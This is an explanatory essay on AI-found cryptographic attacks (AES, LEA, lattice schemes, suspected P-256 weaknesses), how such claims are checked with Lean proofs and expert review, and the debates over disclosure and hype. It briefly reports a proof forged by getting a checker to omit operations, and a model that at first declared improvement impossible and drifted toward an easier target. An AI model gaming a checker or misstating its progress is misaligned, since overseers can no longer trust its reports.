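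Since nobody can run the full attack, Nasr and Carlini checked it in pieces:

- They proved that the right key always produces a matching fingerprint.
- They proved that wrong keys will almost always fail to match, using Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They also tried every case in small examples.
- They ran the whole attack on a miniature version of AES with a 24-bit key. Trying all 17 million keys would have been much quicker, so this was useful only as a test that the parts worked together.
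- They timed the two operations that the full attack repeats most, for both the new attack and the old one.

These checks make a fundamental mistake unlikely. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about how much work the attack requires, because the researchers had to estimate it by multiplying two small measurements by enormous numbers. An error in that estimate could change the figure of 200 to 800 but would hardly affect anyone who uses AES, since the full cipher has three more rounds and the attack is impossible in practice.

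Checking was the slow part of the work on Mythos's attack on 7-round AES, as it is for maintainers with a queue of bug reports. Mythos took about a week to find and refine the attack. Its first responses were that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to prompt it several times to look for new ideas and not switch to an easier cipher. Two researchers then spent nearly a month becoming confident that the result was correct, partly because they weren't cryptographers and had to learn the field. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) puts the checking and writing at several hundred hours. Anthropic says it consulted academics about the validity of its findings, but its announcement doesn't name anyone who checked the AES attack.

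### An attack that runs on a desktop

In the same announcement, Anthropic described an attack on LEA, an internationally standardised cipher for small devices. Mythos found the attack, which covers 13 of the cipher's 24 rounds. The best previous attack needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 units of work. The new one needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a modern desktop computer.

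Anthropic was much more confident in this result than in the AES one, even though it was newer and Anthropic understood it less well. Its researchers could choose a random key and watch the attack recover it. They still had to establish exactly how many plaintexts the attack needs, why some keys are harder to recover, and whether it extends to a fourteenth round.

Anthropic had published a paper and test code for the AES attack, but only a description of the LEA attack, with a promise of full results later. The LEA attack was the easiest to check in principle, but until Anthropic released the program, it was harder for outsiders to check than the AES attack.

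Saarinen used AI to develop an attack on certain weak versions of McEliece, a different type of encryption, and recovered the secret keys for several unsolved challenges from a 2023–24 contest. The hardest one he lists took six minutes on a laptop. He published the keys, so a reader can confirm they are correct without understanding the attack or even having it.

### A quantum attack that nobody could run

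On 30 November 2026, after two weeks of rumours, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography. An internal research version of Claude produced the results. One paper describes a way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. Both are NIST standards for post-quantum cryptography. The other three papers support the security of lattice cryptography, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026).

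The two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make the schemes faster. The best practical attacks ignore those patterns. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the new attack uses these patterns, and so takes less time than an attack on an ordinary lattice of similar size. But it is faster only when a number called the degree is extremely large, and in both standards the degree is only 256.

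An attack can be better in theory but useless in practice. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^(n/2) operations and the new one takes 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²), where *n* is the degree.

| Degree | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The new attack eventually becomes far more efficient as the degree grows, but at degree 256 it is far too slow to be useful. Mathematicians call growth like that of the second formula quasi-polynomial. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also avoid the range where such an attack improves, because their stronger versions add more lattice components of degree 256 instead of raising the degree.

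According to Anthropic's paper, the attack isn't practical against the actual standards. Ryan, of Trail of Bits, advises people who already use the standards to do nothing for now, because changing keys or algorithms in a hurry is more likely to cause a security problem. He still thinks experts should reassess the strength of the standards, since they belong to the class of schemes that the attack targets and someone may improve the attack. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026).

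Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) say the weaknesses they reported without details in early December are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

### What the Lean proofs settle

Anthropic published Lean versions of the proofs along with the papers. A Lean user writes a theorem in precise code and then a proof in small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem as written in the code is true, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. The formal theorems in Anthropic's release are therefore proved.

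Trying to write a proof in formal code can also expose errors in it. In early August the researcher Daniel Simon published a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely related to lattices. Saarinen managed to formalize the algorithm but not the proof, and at least two of the proof's steps looked wrong. Three other researchers then showed that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem.

But Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in the code means the same as the sentence in the paper. Saarinen shows a Lean theorem from OpenAI about the hardness of another lattice problem. It is only a few lines long, but it uses terms such as "NPHardPromise", whose definitions a reader has to find elsewhere in the code. If a definition is subtly different from the usual one, the theorem can be true without being the result the paper announces. A theorem about running time, for example, might count a long calculation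 as a single step. Trail of Bits forged its proof about a quantum circuit in a similar way, by getting Google's program to leave operations out of the count.

Martin reports that, according to Anthropic, only AI models had compared the formal theorems with the papers. As of 1 December, human mathematicians outside the company hadn't checked the proofs either. They would help more by comparing the theorems with the papers than by checking the proofs, because Lean has already checked the proofs, and reading the theorems and their definitions takes much less time than following every step. The models' comparison has some value, but a model could misread a definition in the same way as the model that wrote it.

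Anthropic's release includes a document on where the formal theorems differ from the papers. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) links to it and correctly points out that a formally correct theorem may not match every published claim, and that a theorem about very large lattices doesn't show that anyone can break encryption in practice. To find out what the attack means for ML-KEM, someone has to apply it to ML-KEM's real parameters and estimate the computing resources it would need.

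### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

That estimate came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a newly formed panel of 21 experts. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) was CIRG's first statement and came out on the same day as the papers. Anthropic had shared the results with "several" of the group's members two weeks earlier, on 16 November. The statement doesn't name them, so readers can't tell who had that time to study the work.

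The group concluded that the attack needs far more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and with assumptions that favour the attacker, it would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. CIRG called this scale "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that are better in theory but need far too much computation to use.

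CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it needs. An error in the estimate would be a concern if the attack were close to the limit of what an attacker could compute, but the estimate could be too high by a factor of 2^800 and the attack would still be out of reach. Improvements to the attack are a greater concern. The group expects some soon and doesn't know whether they will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

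It therefore recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. It also advised organisations to choose the highest security level they can support and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. Combining schemes with different mathematical foundations gives further protection. Martin says that ML-KEM now protects about 70 percent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older algorithm. If ML-KEM failed, the older algorithm would still stop attacks by today's computers, but not by a large quantum computer.

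The group also asked AI developers to report their failed attacks, including what they tried, which systems they could not break, and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic had said it found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on schemes that use unstructured lattices. CIRG considered the results on unstructured lattices, together with the supporting theorems, meaningful evidence that those schemes are secure. Readers could judge how much weight to give the failed searches if they knew how long the model had searched and could compare that with the sixty hours it took to find the flaw in HAWK.

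## What happens when a weakness is announced but not described?

Anthropic released its lattice papers with proofs and an outside assessment. Two days later, the US government announced that AI companies had found other weaknesses, in cryptography already in use, but gave no details. The public had spent a weekend guessing about the lattice papers, and the announcement started a second round of guessing that was harder to settle.

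### The rumours before 30 November

In November, MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan hosted a closed meeting where researchers discussed work Anthropic had shared, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's reporting. On Sunday 29 November, Steve Weis, an Anthropic engineer and co-author of the HAWK paper, posted a link to the new Cryptography Incident Review Group's website. Rumours that an AI lab had broken something picked up immediately. Weis later said that the group was independent and that he hadn't meant his post as an announcement.

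The most alarming rumour was about RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors. When someone on X claimed that a leading lab might have cracked RSA with 2,048-bit keys, Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people".

On Monday morning the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had a copy of Anthropic's unpublished paper. He called the result very significant, but said it didn't concern RSA and that he didn't believe it affected Bitcoin or Ethereum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a theoretical breakthrough was coming and wouldn't put any deployed system in imminent danger. Anthropic published the papers later that day, and both men turned out to be right.

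Some people doubted Kobeissi. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) describes how he answered one mocking reply with a hash of the paper's title. Within hours, the security researcher Michael Debono had posted a title about quantum algorithms and lattices that matched the hash. The match proved that Kobeissi knew the title, but it also made the title public, because a hash is poor protection for anything so short and predictable.

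His denial covered only one paper, so it didn't rule out that a lab had some other result about RSA or anything else, although many people seem to have thought it did. There was a hint of something else on the same Monday. *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes a report in The Information that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions might break cryptography. He feared that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". His examples included factoring, discrete logarithms and lattices, which together underlie nearly all public-key cryptography, so the list didn't point to a particular target.

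### Two notices on one day

On Wednesday 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography in use. NSA also published its own notice for the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems. MIT Technology Review reported that the announcements came on Thursday, but both are dated Wednesday.

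NIST posted a short statement late the next day. Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST hadn't linked to the statement from its home page or news pages. On Saturday Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings.

| Date | Issuer | On the danger | On what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December | NSA, with CISA and ONCD | The advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography | Industry and government should upgrade "expeditiously" |
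| 2 December | NSA alone | With quantum computing, "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" | Owners of national security systems should speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography at once |
| 3 December | NIST, as reported by Soghoian | Confident in its post-quantum standards | Speed up aggressively, and expect earlier dates for retiring the older standards |
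| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public" | Follow the government's advice |

The two notices of 2 December are compatible if read closely, although The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile them. The NSA applied "significant" to the discoveries and quantum computing together, and didn't say how soon the harm would come. The three agencies denied only that the threat was both immediate and widespread. An attack that a few rich governments could run today against chosen targets would fit both notices.

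The audiences also differ. Some military secrets have to last for decades, and the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. An attack that becomes practical in 2035 is therefore a serious problem for those secrets now. The companies' phrase, "the public", does not rule out a threat to governments.

Few readers parse official notices carefully. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went well beyond what the NSA had written. On the same day, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

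Some of the urgency predated the discoveries. President Trump had signed an executive order in June to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Even so, Edoardo Persichetti, who researches mathematical cryptography, described a warning like this from the NSA as "quite rare" in Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the warning the same day.

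### Guessing the algorithm from the advice

Within hours, cryptographers were trying to work out the target from the NSA's instructions, and most settled on elliptic curves with 256-bit keys. In elliptic-curve cryptography, a computer adds a fixed point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. An attacker has to recover the secret number from the two points, a task called the discrete logarithm problem. On a good 256-bit curve, the best published method for an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 steps. Two such curves, P-256 and Curve25519, secure most web connections that don't yet use post-quantum cryptography.

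Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, made the fullest argument:

- The news came from AI companies, and the NSA mentioned no progress in building quantum computers. The attack therefore probably runs on ordinary machines.
- The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, which are larger. That picks out P-256 and Curve25519.
- It also listed pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about 256 bits.
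- It didn't list RSA, and it accepted 3,072-bit RSA and P-384 as stopgaps.

He concluded that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He took the three agencies' milder wording to mean that the attack is barely practical and few organisations could afford it.

The NSA's omission of P-256 is weak evidence of a new break. Kobeissi replied that the agency had already dropped it from its approved list a decade earlier. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, adds that the NSA usually recommends only one algorithm from each family, so leaving out the others doesn't mean they are insecure. The agency may just have been telling people to follow its old list.

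More hints followed on 3 December. Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, though he didn't know the details and warned that cryptographers use "broken" in their own sense. Chrome's security team announced that the browser would stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys from 15 March 2027. By 5 December the rumours were specific enough that Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, asked how strong a 256-bit curve would be if they were true.

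Chrome's plan is the best of these clues, because changing which certificates a browser trusts takes a lot of work and annoys people. Google had also endorsed the government's guidance, so its engineers may have known more than outsiders. But they may have been following the same public advice as everyone else, and Schneier's source may have been repeating the same inference. P-256 is a good guess, but neither the government nor the two companies confirmed it in their statements up to 5 December.

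Even a confirmed name would not show how practical the attack is. An attacker who can do a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years to recover one key if it takes 2^128 steps. If someone found a way to do it in 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, but the attack would still take 40,000 years. At 2^80 steps, it would take two weeks. int08h also asks what the attacker needs besides the public key. An attack that requires many signatures from one device is much less alarming than one that requires only the public key.

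### What Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed

The companies' statement of 5 December settled some of this. 

| Public | Not public |
|---|---|
| Researchers at each company separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models | Whether they found the same weakness |
| The weaknesses are in the mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms and key sizes they affect |
| NIST's post-quantum standards aren't affected | The method, and how much computation it takes |
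| Both companies told the US government "promptly" | When they found the weaknesses and when they reported them |
| Both will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, and critical ones sooner | Whether everyone else needs to move as fast |

It matters a great deal whether the companies found the same weakness. If two labs found it independently within months, a third could well find it soon, so the case for keeping it secret for long is poor. If they found different weaknesses, more may be found.

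Without dates, outsiders also can't check the word "promptly". The companies could have published a hash commitment to each report to show that the discovery was made no later than the commitment's publication date, but the statement contains none.

### Bitcoin's fall

Bitcoin owners authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures, so traders had reason to worry. The price closed near $59,600 on Tuesday 1 December, the day before the two notices. Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince* that it was at a two-year low by Thursday. On Saturday afternoon it was about $43,200, more than a quarter below Tuesday's close.

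The timing suggests that the warnings contributed to the fall, but it doesn't show how much. Saturday's trading is better evidence that cryptographic news was moving the price. Within three minutes of the companies' statement, bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, but it lost the gain by mid-afternoon. These price moves don't help establish whether bitcoin's signatures are weak, since most traders were reading the same vague notices as everyone else.

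### Should they have named it?

The case for withholding the method begins with the lack of a patch. NIST has already standardised the replacements, but installing them everywhere takes years. American and British authorities had been aiming for the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Even Anthropic and OpenAI, who know exactly what is wrong, expect to need until 2027. If they published the method now, anyone who could afford the computing would have years to attack vulnerable systems.

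Naming a vulnerable algorithm without describing the attack would also help attackers, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, as Gidney warned. Someone with a capable model could then focus the whole search on that algorithm.

Much of this protection was gone by the evening of 2 December. To give operators useful advice, the NSA had to list what to replace, and experts used the list to guess what the flaw was, much as attackers study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The remaining benefit of silence is that attackers can't be certain the experts guessed right.

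Operators can't be certain either, and they have to spend money based on a guess. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote that his company had been briefed and that people should assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Valsorda thought RSA might be fine for now. A hospital might have servers that identify themselves with P-256 certificates and older equipment that can't yet use post-quantum signatures. On Valsorda's reading, it should switch those certificates to 3,072-bit RSA this winter. If Prince is right to suspect RSA, that work could be wasted.

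Both men want people to adopt post-quantum cryptography quickly. Valsorda's first step, using it to agree on keys for web connections, makes sense whichever algorithm is weak. The uncertainty most harms organisations that can't take that step soon and have to choose a stopgap.

Soghoian worries that people will rush the whole job. He compares this to replacing two-digit dates before the year 2000 without the years of planning and testing, and cites November's air traffic outage as an example of the damage a bad network change can do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, has urged people to treat the advice as a strategic priority rather than an emergency. That is sensible for most of them, but it would be more convincing if operators could see for themselves why it isn't an emergency.

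Only a few people can check the claim. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they talked. In 2008 Kaminsky at least briefed a prominent doubter, who then changed his mind in public. Prince has vouched for this claim, but he runs a company that sells security services and he hadn't been a sceptic. A zero-knowledge proof would be awkward, since a simple one has to reveal its target.

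There is still fairly good evidence that the weaknesses are real. British officials have confirmed that an undisclosed discovery exists, but say it is no immediate threat. Two companies have brought forward a costly migration by several years. In July, HAWK's designers checked Anthropic's published attack on it and confirmed that it was correct. But outsiders can't judge how bad the weaknesses are. A few companies and officials know, and they decide when to share that knowledge. It is also worth a lot of money, because bitcoin's price is moving by thousands of dollars in a week.

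The companies seem right to keep the method secret. Withholding the name was defensible until the NSA published its list, but it is harder to justify now that the people most able to exploit the flaw have probably read the same analyses as everyone else. The companies could also publish a rough estimate of the effort an attack would take, such as whether a national laboratory would need a week or a century to attack one key. Hospitals could then judge how quickly to act, while attackers would learn very little about how to proceed.

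### ROCA, where a test came before the method

In 2017 a group of mostly Czech researchers faced a similar choice and disclosed their findings in stages. They had discovered that a software library from the German chipmaker Infineon generated weak RSA keys, a flaw they called ROCA. Millions of identity cards, security tokens and laptops contained the affected chips. The researchers told Infineon in February and agreed to wait eight months before going public. On 16 October they announced the flaw and released a tool that anyone could use to test a key. They published the method about two weeks later.

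The tool worked because Infineon's library generated prime numbers that followed a pattern. Dividing an affected public key by 11, for example, always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10. A healthy key can leave any remainder from 1 to 10, so it has a one in five chance of leaving 1 or 10. Repeating the test with other small primes makes a false alarm very unlikely, so the owner of a key could quickly learn whether to replace it.

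The researchers also published estimates that an attack would cost $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key, which let people decide which keys were worth stealing. Estonia, whose national identity cards used the chips, had received a private warning in late August. It moved the cards from RSA to elliptic-curve keys through a remote update and suspended the old certificates in early November.

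However, anyone who read the testing tool's code could see the pattern in the keys, and the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange reconstructed an attack without waiting for the paper. Releasing the tool two weeks before the method therefore protected owners less than it appeared to, though it gave many of them enough time to check their keys.

ROCA affected keys from one library, so owners needed a test to tell bad keys from good ones. If the weakness of 2026 is in the mathematics of a whole scheme, it affects every key of that type, and owners can identify affected keys by the scheme's name. The NSA's list is a crude version of ROCA's tool, because it flags the right keys only if the weak algorithms are on it, and it may flag many sound keys too. Estonia's cards also had a sound alternative built in, but the NSA warns that some devices can't change the algorithm that checks their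 built-in software, and their owners may have to replace the hardware.

### Telling a government first

A mathematical weakness has no maintainer to notify. Anthropic and OpenAI took the weaknesses they found to the US government and consulted it closely about "what to disclose and when". That gave defenders of government systems a head start. But the NSA also gathers intelligence by reading other countries' messages, so it has a reason to want a weakness to last.

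The United States has a procedure for this conflict, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. When an agency learns of an unknown flaw, officials from several departments weigh the benefit of telling the maker against the value of using the flaw for spying. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If it doesn't, no formal procedure governed how officials advised the two companies.

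Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, suspects that the NSA already knew of the weakness, partly because the agency dropped P-256 from its list in 2015. This is speculation based on a guess that P-256 is the target. The NSA has faced similar suspicion before. In 2014 Bloomberg reported, citing two anonymous sources, that the agency had known about Heartbleed for at least two years and had used it. The NSA denied this.

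The timing of the NSA's December warning counts slightly in the agency's favour. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Axios as reporting that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. An agency that wanted to exploit the weakness for as long as possible would be unlikely to rush to tell everyone to stop using the affected systems.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours, usually long before a patch exists. The rules also forbid anyone who finds a flaw from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Critics fear that the reports reach Chinese intelligence agencies before the flaws are fixed. The 48-hour deadline applies to manufacturers, so it isn't clear that it would cover a Chinese AI developer with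 a finding like this one.

The US may also be moving towards a compulsory first look for its government. On 6 December Reuters reported that the NSA was weighing rules for AI research on cryptography. The rules could require security clearances and give the government the first view of any findings, according to *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). They could also limit how far commercial AI users can search for weaknesses, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. In the 1980s, according to int08h, the NSA sought a standing committee to review academic cryptography papers before publication.

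Reuters also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused such research, and Axios reported that the Trump administration had asked them to. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA on 8 December disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. All three accounts could be true if the request came from another part of the administration.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, had made the case against limits two days before the Reuters report. Her *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that stress-testing strengthens cryptography and that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026) adds that she doesn't think the recent findings show current encryption failing. Anthropic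 and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, a day before the news that they had paused.

Her argument is strong against a ban, because American rules don't bind labs in other countries. It doesn't fully address the officials' other fear, reported by Axios, that China could steal the American labs' work. Better security and perhaps clearances would reduce that risk without stopping the research.

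Limits on commercial users would also make it harder for outsiders to check claims like these, because they need capable models to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI are already strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. An independent cryptographer who wants to find out whether P-256 is weak may have to work without those models.

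## Why do announcements run ahead of the evidence?

Announcements can run ahead of the evidence even when everyone involved is honest, because models find possible flaws faster than people can check them, and the most convincing evidence often has to stay secret. Companies also profit from bold claims. That is a better reason to distrust the claims than slow checking or secrecy, but critics often blame the profit motive for gaps in the evidence that have an innocent cause.

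### How honest announcements get ahead

Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, Anthropic's list of candidate findings grew by about 91 a day, while the outside firms reviewed about 27 a day. At those rates, the reviewed share would level off at about 30 percent, however long the company waited before publishing a total. Checking is also slower than discovery for mathematical results. Mythos took a week to produce its attack on seven-round AES, and two researchers took nearly a month to check it.

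The most alarming claims tend to have the least public evidence when they first appear, because finders have the most reason to keep secret the flaws that would do the most harm and take the longest to fix. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the potential vulnerabilities Anthropic was describing. The company could have waited to speak until more of the evidence was public, but then the owners of important software would have lost months of warning.

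Careless wording also contributes. In its main April announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had used Mythos to identify "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities", many of them critical. It explained only in a separate technical post that this claim rested on a projection from 198 reviewed reports. In the opening lines of its November dashboard, Anthropic says it has disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects. "Reports" would have been more accurate than "vulnerabilities", because 3,225 of them went to maintainers without outside review and some may be false alarms.

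Press coverage can inflate a figure even if companies estimate it honestly and journalists copy it correctly. Suppose ten companies each estimate something whose true value is 1,000, and each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 500 and 1,500. If only the highest estimate makes the news, readers will see a figure of about 1,410 on average, which is 41 percent too high.

### Who gains from a bold claim?

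The commercial motive is well documented. Anthropic's sales page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* promotes its Claude Security product alongside Project Glasswing and Mythos 5. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company's advances in coding and cybersecurity had attracted new business customers. AISLE and Wiz also sell the kind of tool that their discoveries advertise. It is still only an inference that any of these companies inflated a claim to sell more.

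Investors give Anthropic another reason to impress people. In April, Fortune (2026) valued the company at about $380 billion, said it was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and suggested that withholding Mythos could benefit it in the long run. By late May, investors valued it at $965 billion. It filed confidentially for the share sale on 1 June and widened access to Mythos the next day, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Opens Claude Mythos To 150 Companies*. The shares began trading on 19 November.

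Those dates are documented, but the claim that Anthropic timed its security news to suit them is an inference. Investors also had more ordinary reasons to value the company highly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue growth at 45 percent, which he considered disappointing.

Rivalry between the labs is also documented. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its competitors unless AI can help it build better AI. Being first also brings scientific credit, which gives labs a reason to announce results early. But nothing published links this rivalry to the wording of a particular security claim, and Anthropic and OpenAI chose to announce their secret cryptographic findings together.

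The evidence is weakest for political motives. Walsh (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything*, suggests that frightening news creates pressure for regulation designed to benefit Anthropic and OpenAI, but he offers no document or witness. A week later, people in Washington were discussing rules that would restrict those companies' own research, which would be a strange result if the companies had been lobbying for favorable rules. One could equally guess that Anthropic wanted to look useful to the government because it was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, as Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*. Nearly every large company wants something from the government, so one could make a similar guess about almost any of them.

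News outlets have motives too, since alarming headlines attract readers. In *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (2026), Tangermann called the lattice papers "a total nothing burger". Within days, he covered the NSA's notice with a headline claim that AI labs had broken major encryption protocols. The first description was too dismissive and the second too alarming. Anyone can see that both needed qualifying, but nobody outside the newsroom can tell whether the qualifications were left out to attract readers or in haste.

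### Five claims in one sentence

The statement "Our model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities" combines five claims, and people can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

| Claim | Evidence that would settle it | Where it stood for Mythos in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The vulnerabilities exist | Outside reviewers' or maintainers' verdicts on a random sample | Firms had judged 6,009 findings from Anthropic's scans valid, but the sample wasn't random |
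| They are serious | Maintainers' severity ratings, or attacks that work with normal protections on | Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 as high or critical by May, but maintainers often give lower ratings than Claude |
| They are new | A search of earlier bug reports, patches and CVE records | Mostly plausible, though 18 published findings had patches older than Anthropic's reports |
| The model found them unaided | Complete logs, including failed runs and everything people chose or suggested | Anthropic has described its method, but outsiders can't inspect all the logs |
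| Other tools could not find them | Rival tools given the same code, budget and amount of help | Open, since the published comparisons used different conditions |

Anthropic said in its April announcement that the flaws existed, that many were critical and that the software's developers hadn't known about them. It also said that Mythos had found nearly all of them "entirely autonomously, without any human steering". It didn't say that every other tool would have missed them, though its decision to withhold the model may have led readers to assume so.

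Novelty can be hard to establish. A zero-day is a flaw the developer doesn't know about, so a flaw that attackers have used for years can still qualify, while one that another researcher reported last week does not, even if the model found it independently. In the PHP case, part of the evidence had been in a public bug report since 2020, so whether the discovery was new depends on whether that report means the developer knew about the flaw.

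"Unaided" is a matter of degree, because people still chose the programs and built the set-up around the model, and a person advised the models on managing the HAWK project. The discoveries are still real, but a company that buys the same model without the same set-up may get much less out of it. The best test would be for outsiders to run the published method on software they choose, without giving hints, and count the failures.

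The claim that other tools could not have found a flaw is the hardest to support. A single success refutes it, while failures only make success less likely. If an older model fails to find a flaw in 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, since a model that good would fail 20 times in a row about one time in twenty:

0.86^20 ≈ 0.05.

Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD a thousand times. A model with a 0.5 percent chance of finding a given flaw in each run would have a 99 percent chance of finding it at least once in a thousand runs, so it is unfair to judge a rival model on three.

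### The ransomware paper that MIT withdrew

A claim can spread far even when nobody has established that the thing it counts exists. In April 2025, for example, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues announced in the subtitle of *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were driven by AI. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

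The trade press reported the 80.83 percent figure as fact, and its two decimal places made it look like a measurement. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered that share of about 2,800 attacks from 2023 and 2024, and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

Security researchers then criticized the paper. Gooding (2025) pointed out in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* that none of the CISA advisories the paper cited as evidence mentioned AI. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks many ransomware groups, said the paper falsely described almost every major group as using AI and gave no evidence. It even included Emotet, malware that he said had been gone for years. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

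MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October, the day after Gooding's article, and Techzine reported that a revised version was coming. Beaumont also complained about a conflict of interest. Safe Security sold an AI product as a defence against the problem, and he said the paper didn't disclose that its lead author sat on the company's advisory board. The title page did identify the two Safe Security employees, so a careful reader could have seen that a vendor was involved.

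The general idea had some support. Anthropic says in its 2026 prospectus that attackers have already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware in high-profile attacks. But the paper needed evidence that AI had played a part in each attack it counted, and its critics found none. The figure circulated for more than six months before MIT withdrew the paper, even though anyone could have checked the cited advisories in an afternoon.

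### Ten problems that mathematicians had already solved

OpenAI staff made a different mistake in October 2025. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

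Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". When his website listed a problem as open, it meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved it. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post.

The solutions were correct but not new, so checking the mathematics would not have exposed the error in the claim. The model had still done something useful, because an old result can be hard to find if its author used different terms or published it in an obscure journal. If Weil had called it a literature search, few people would have objected, but the announcement would also have attracted little attention.

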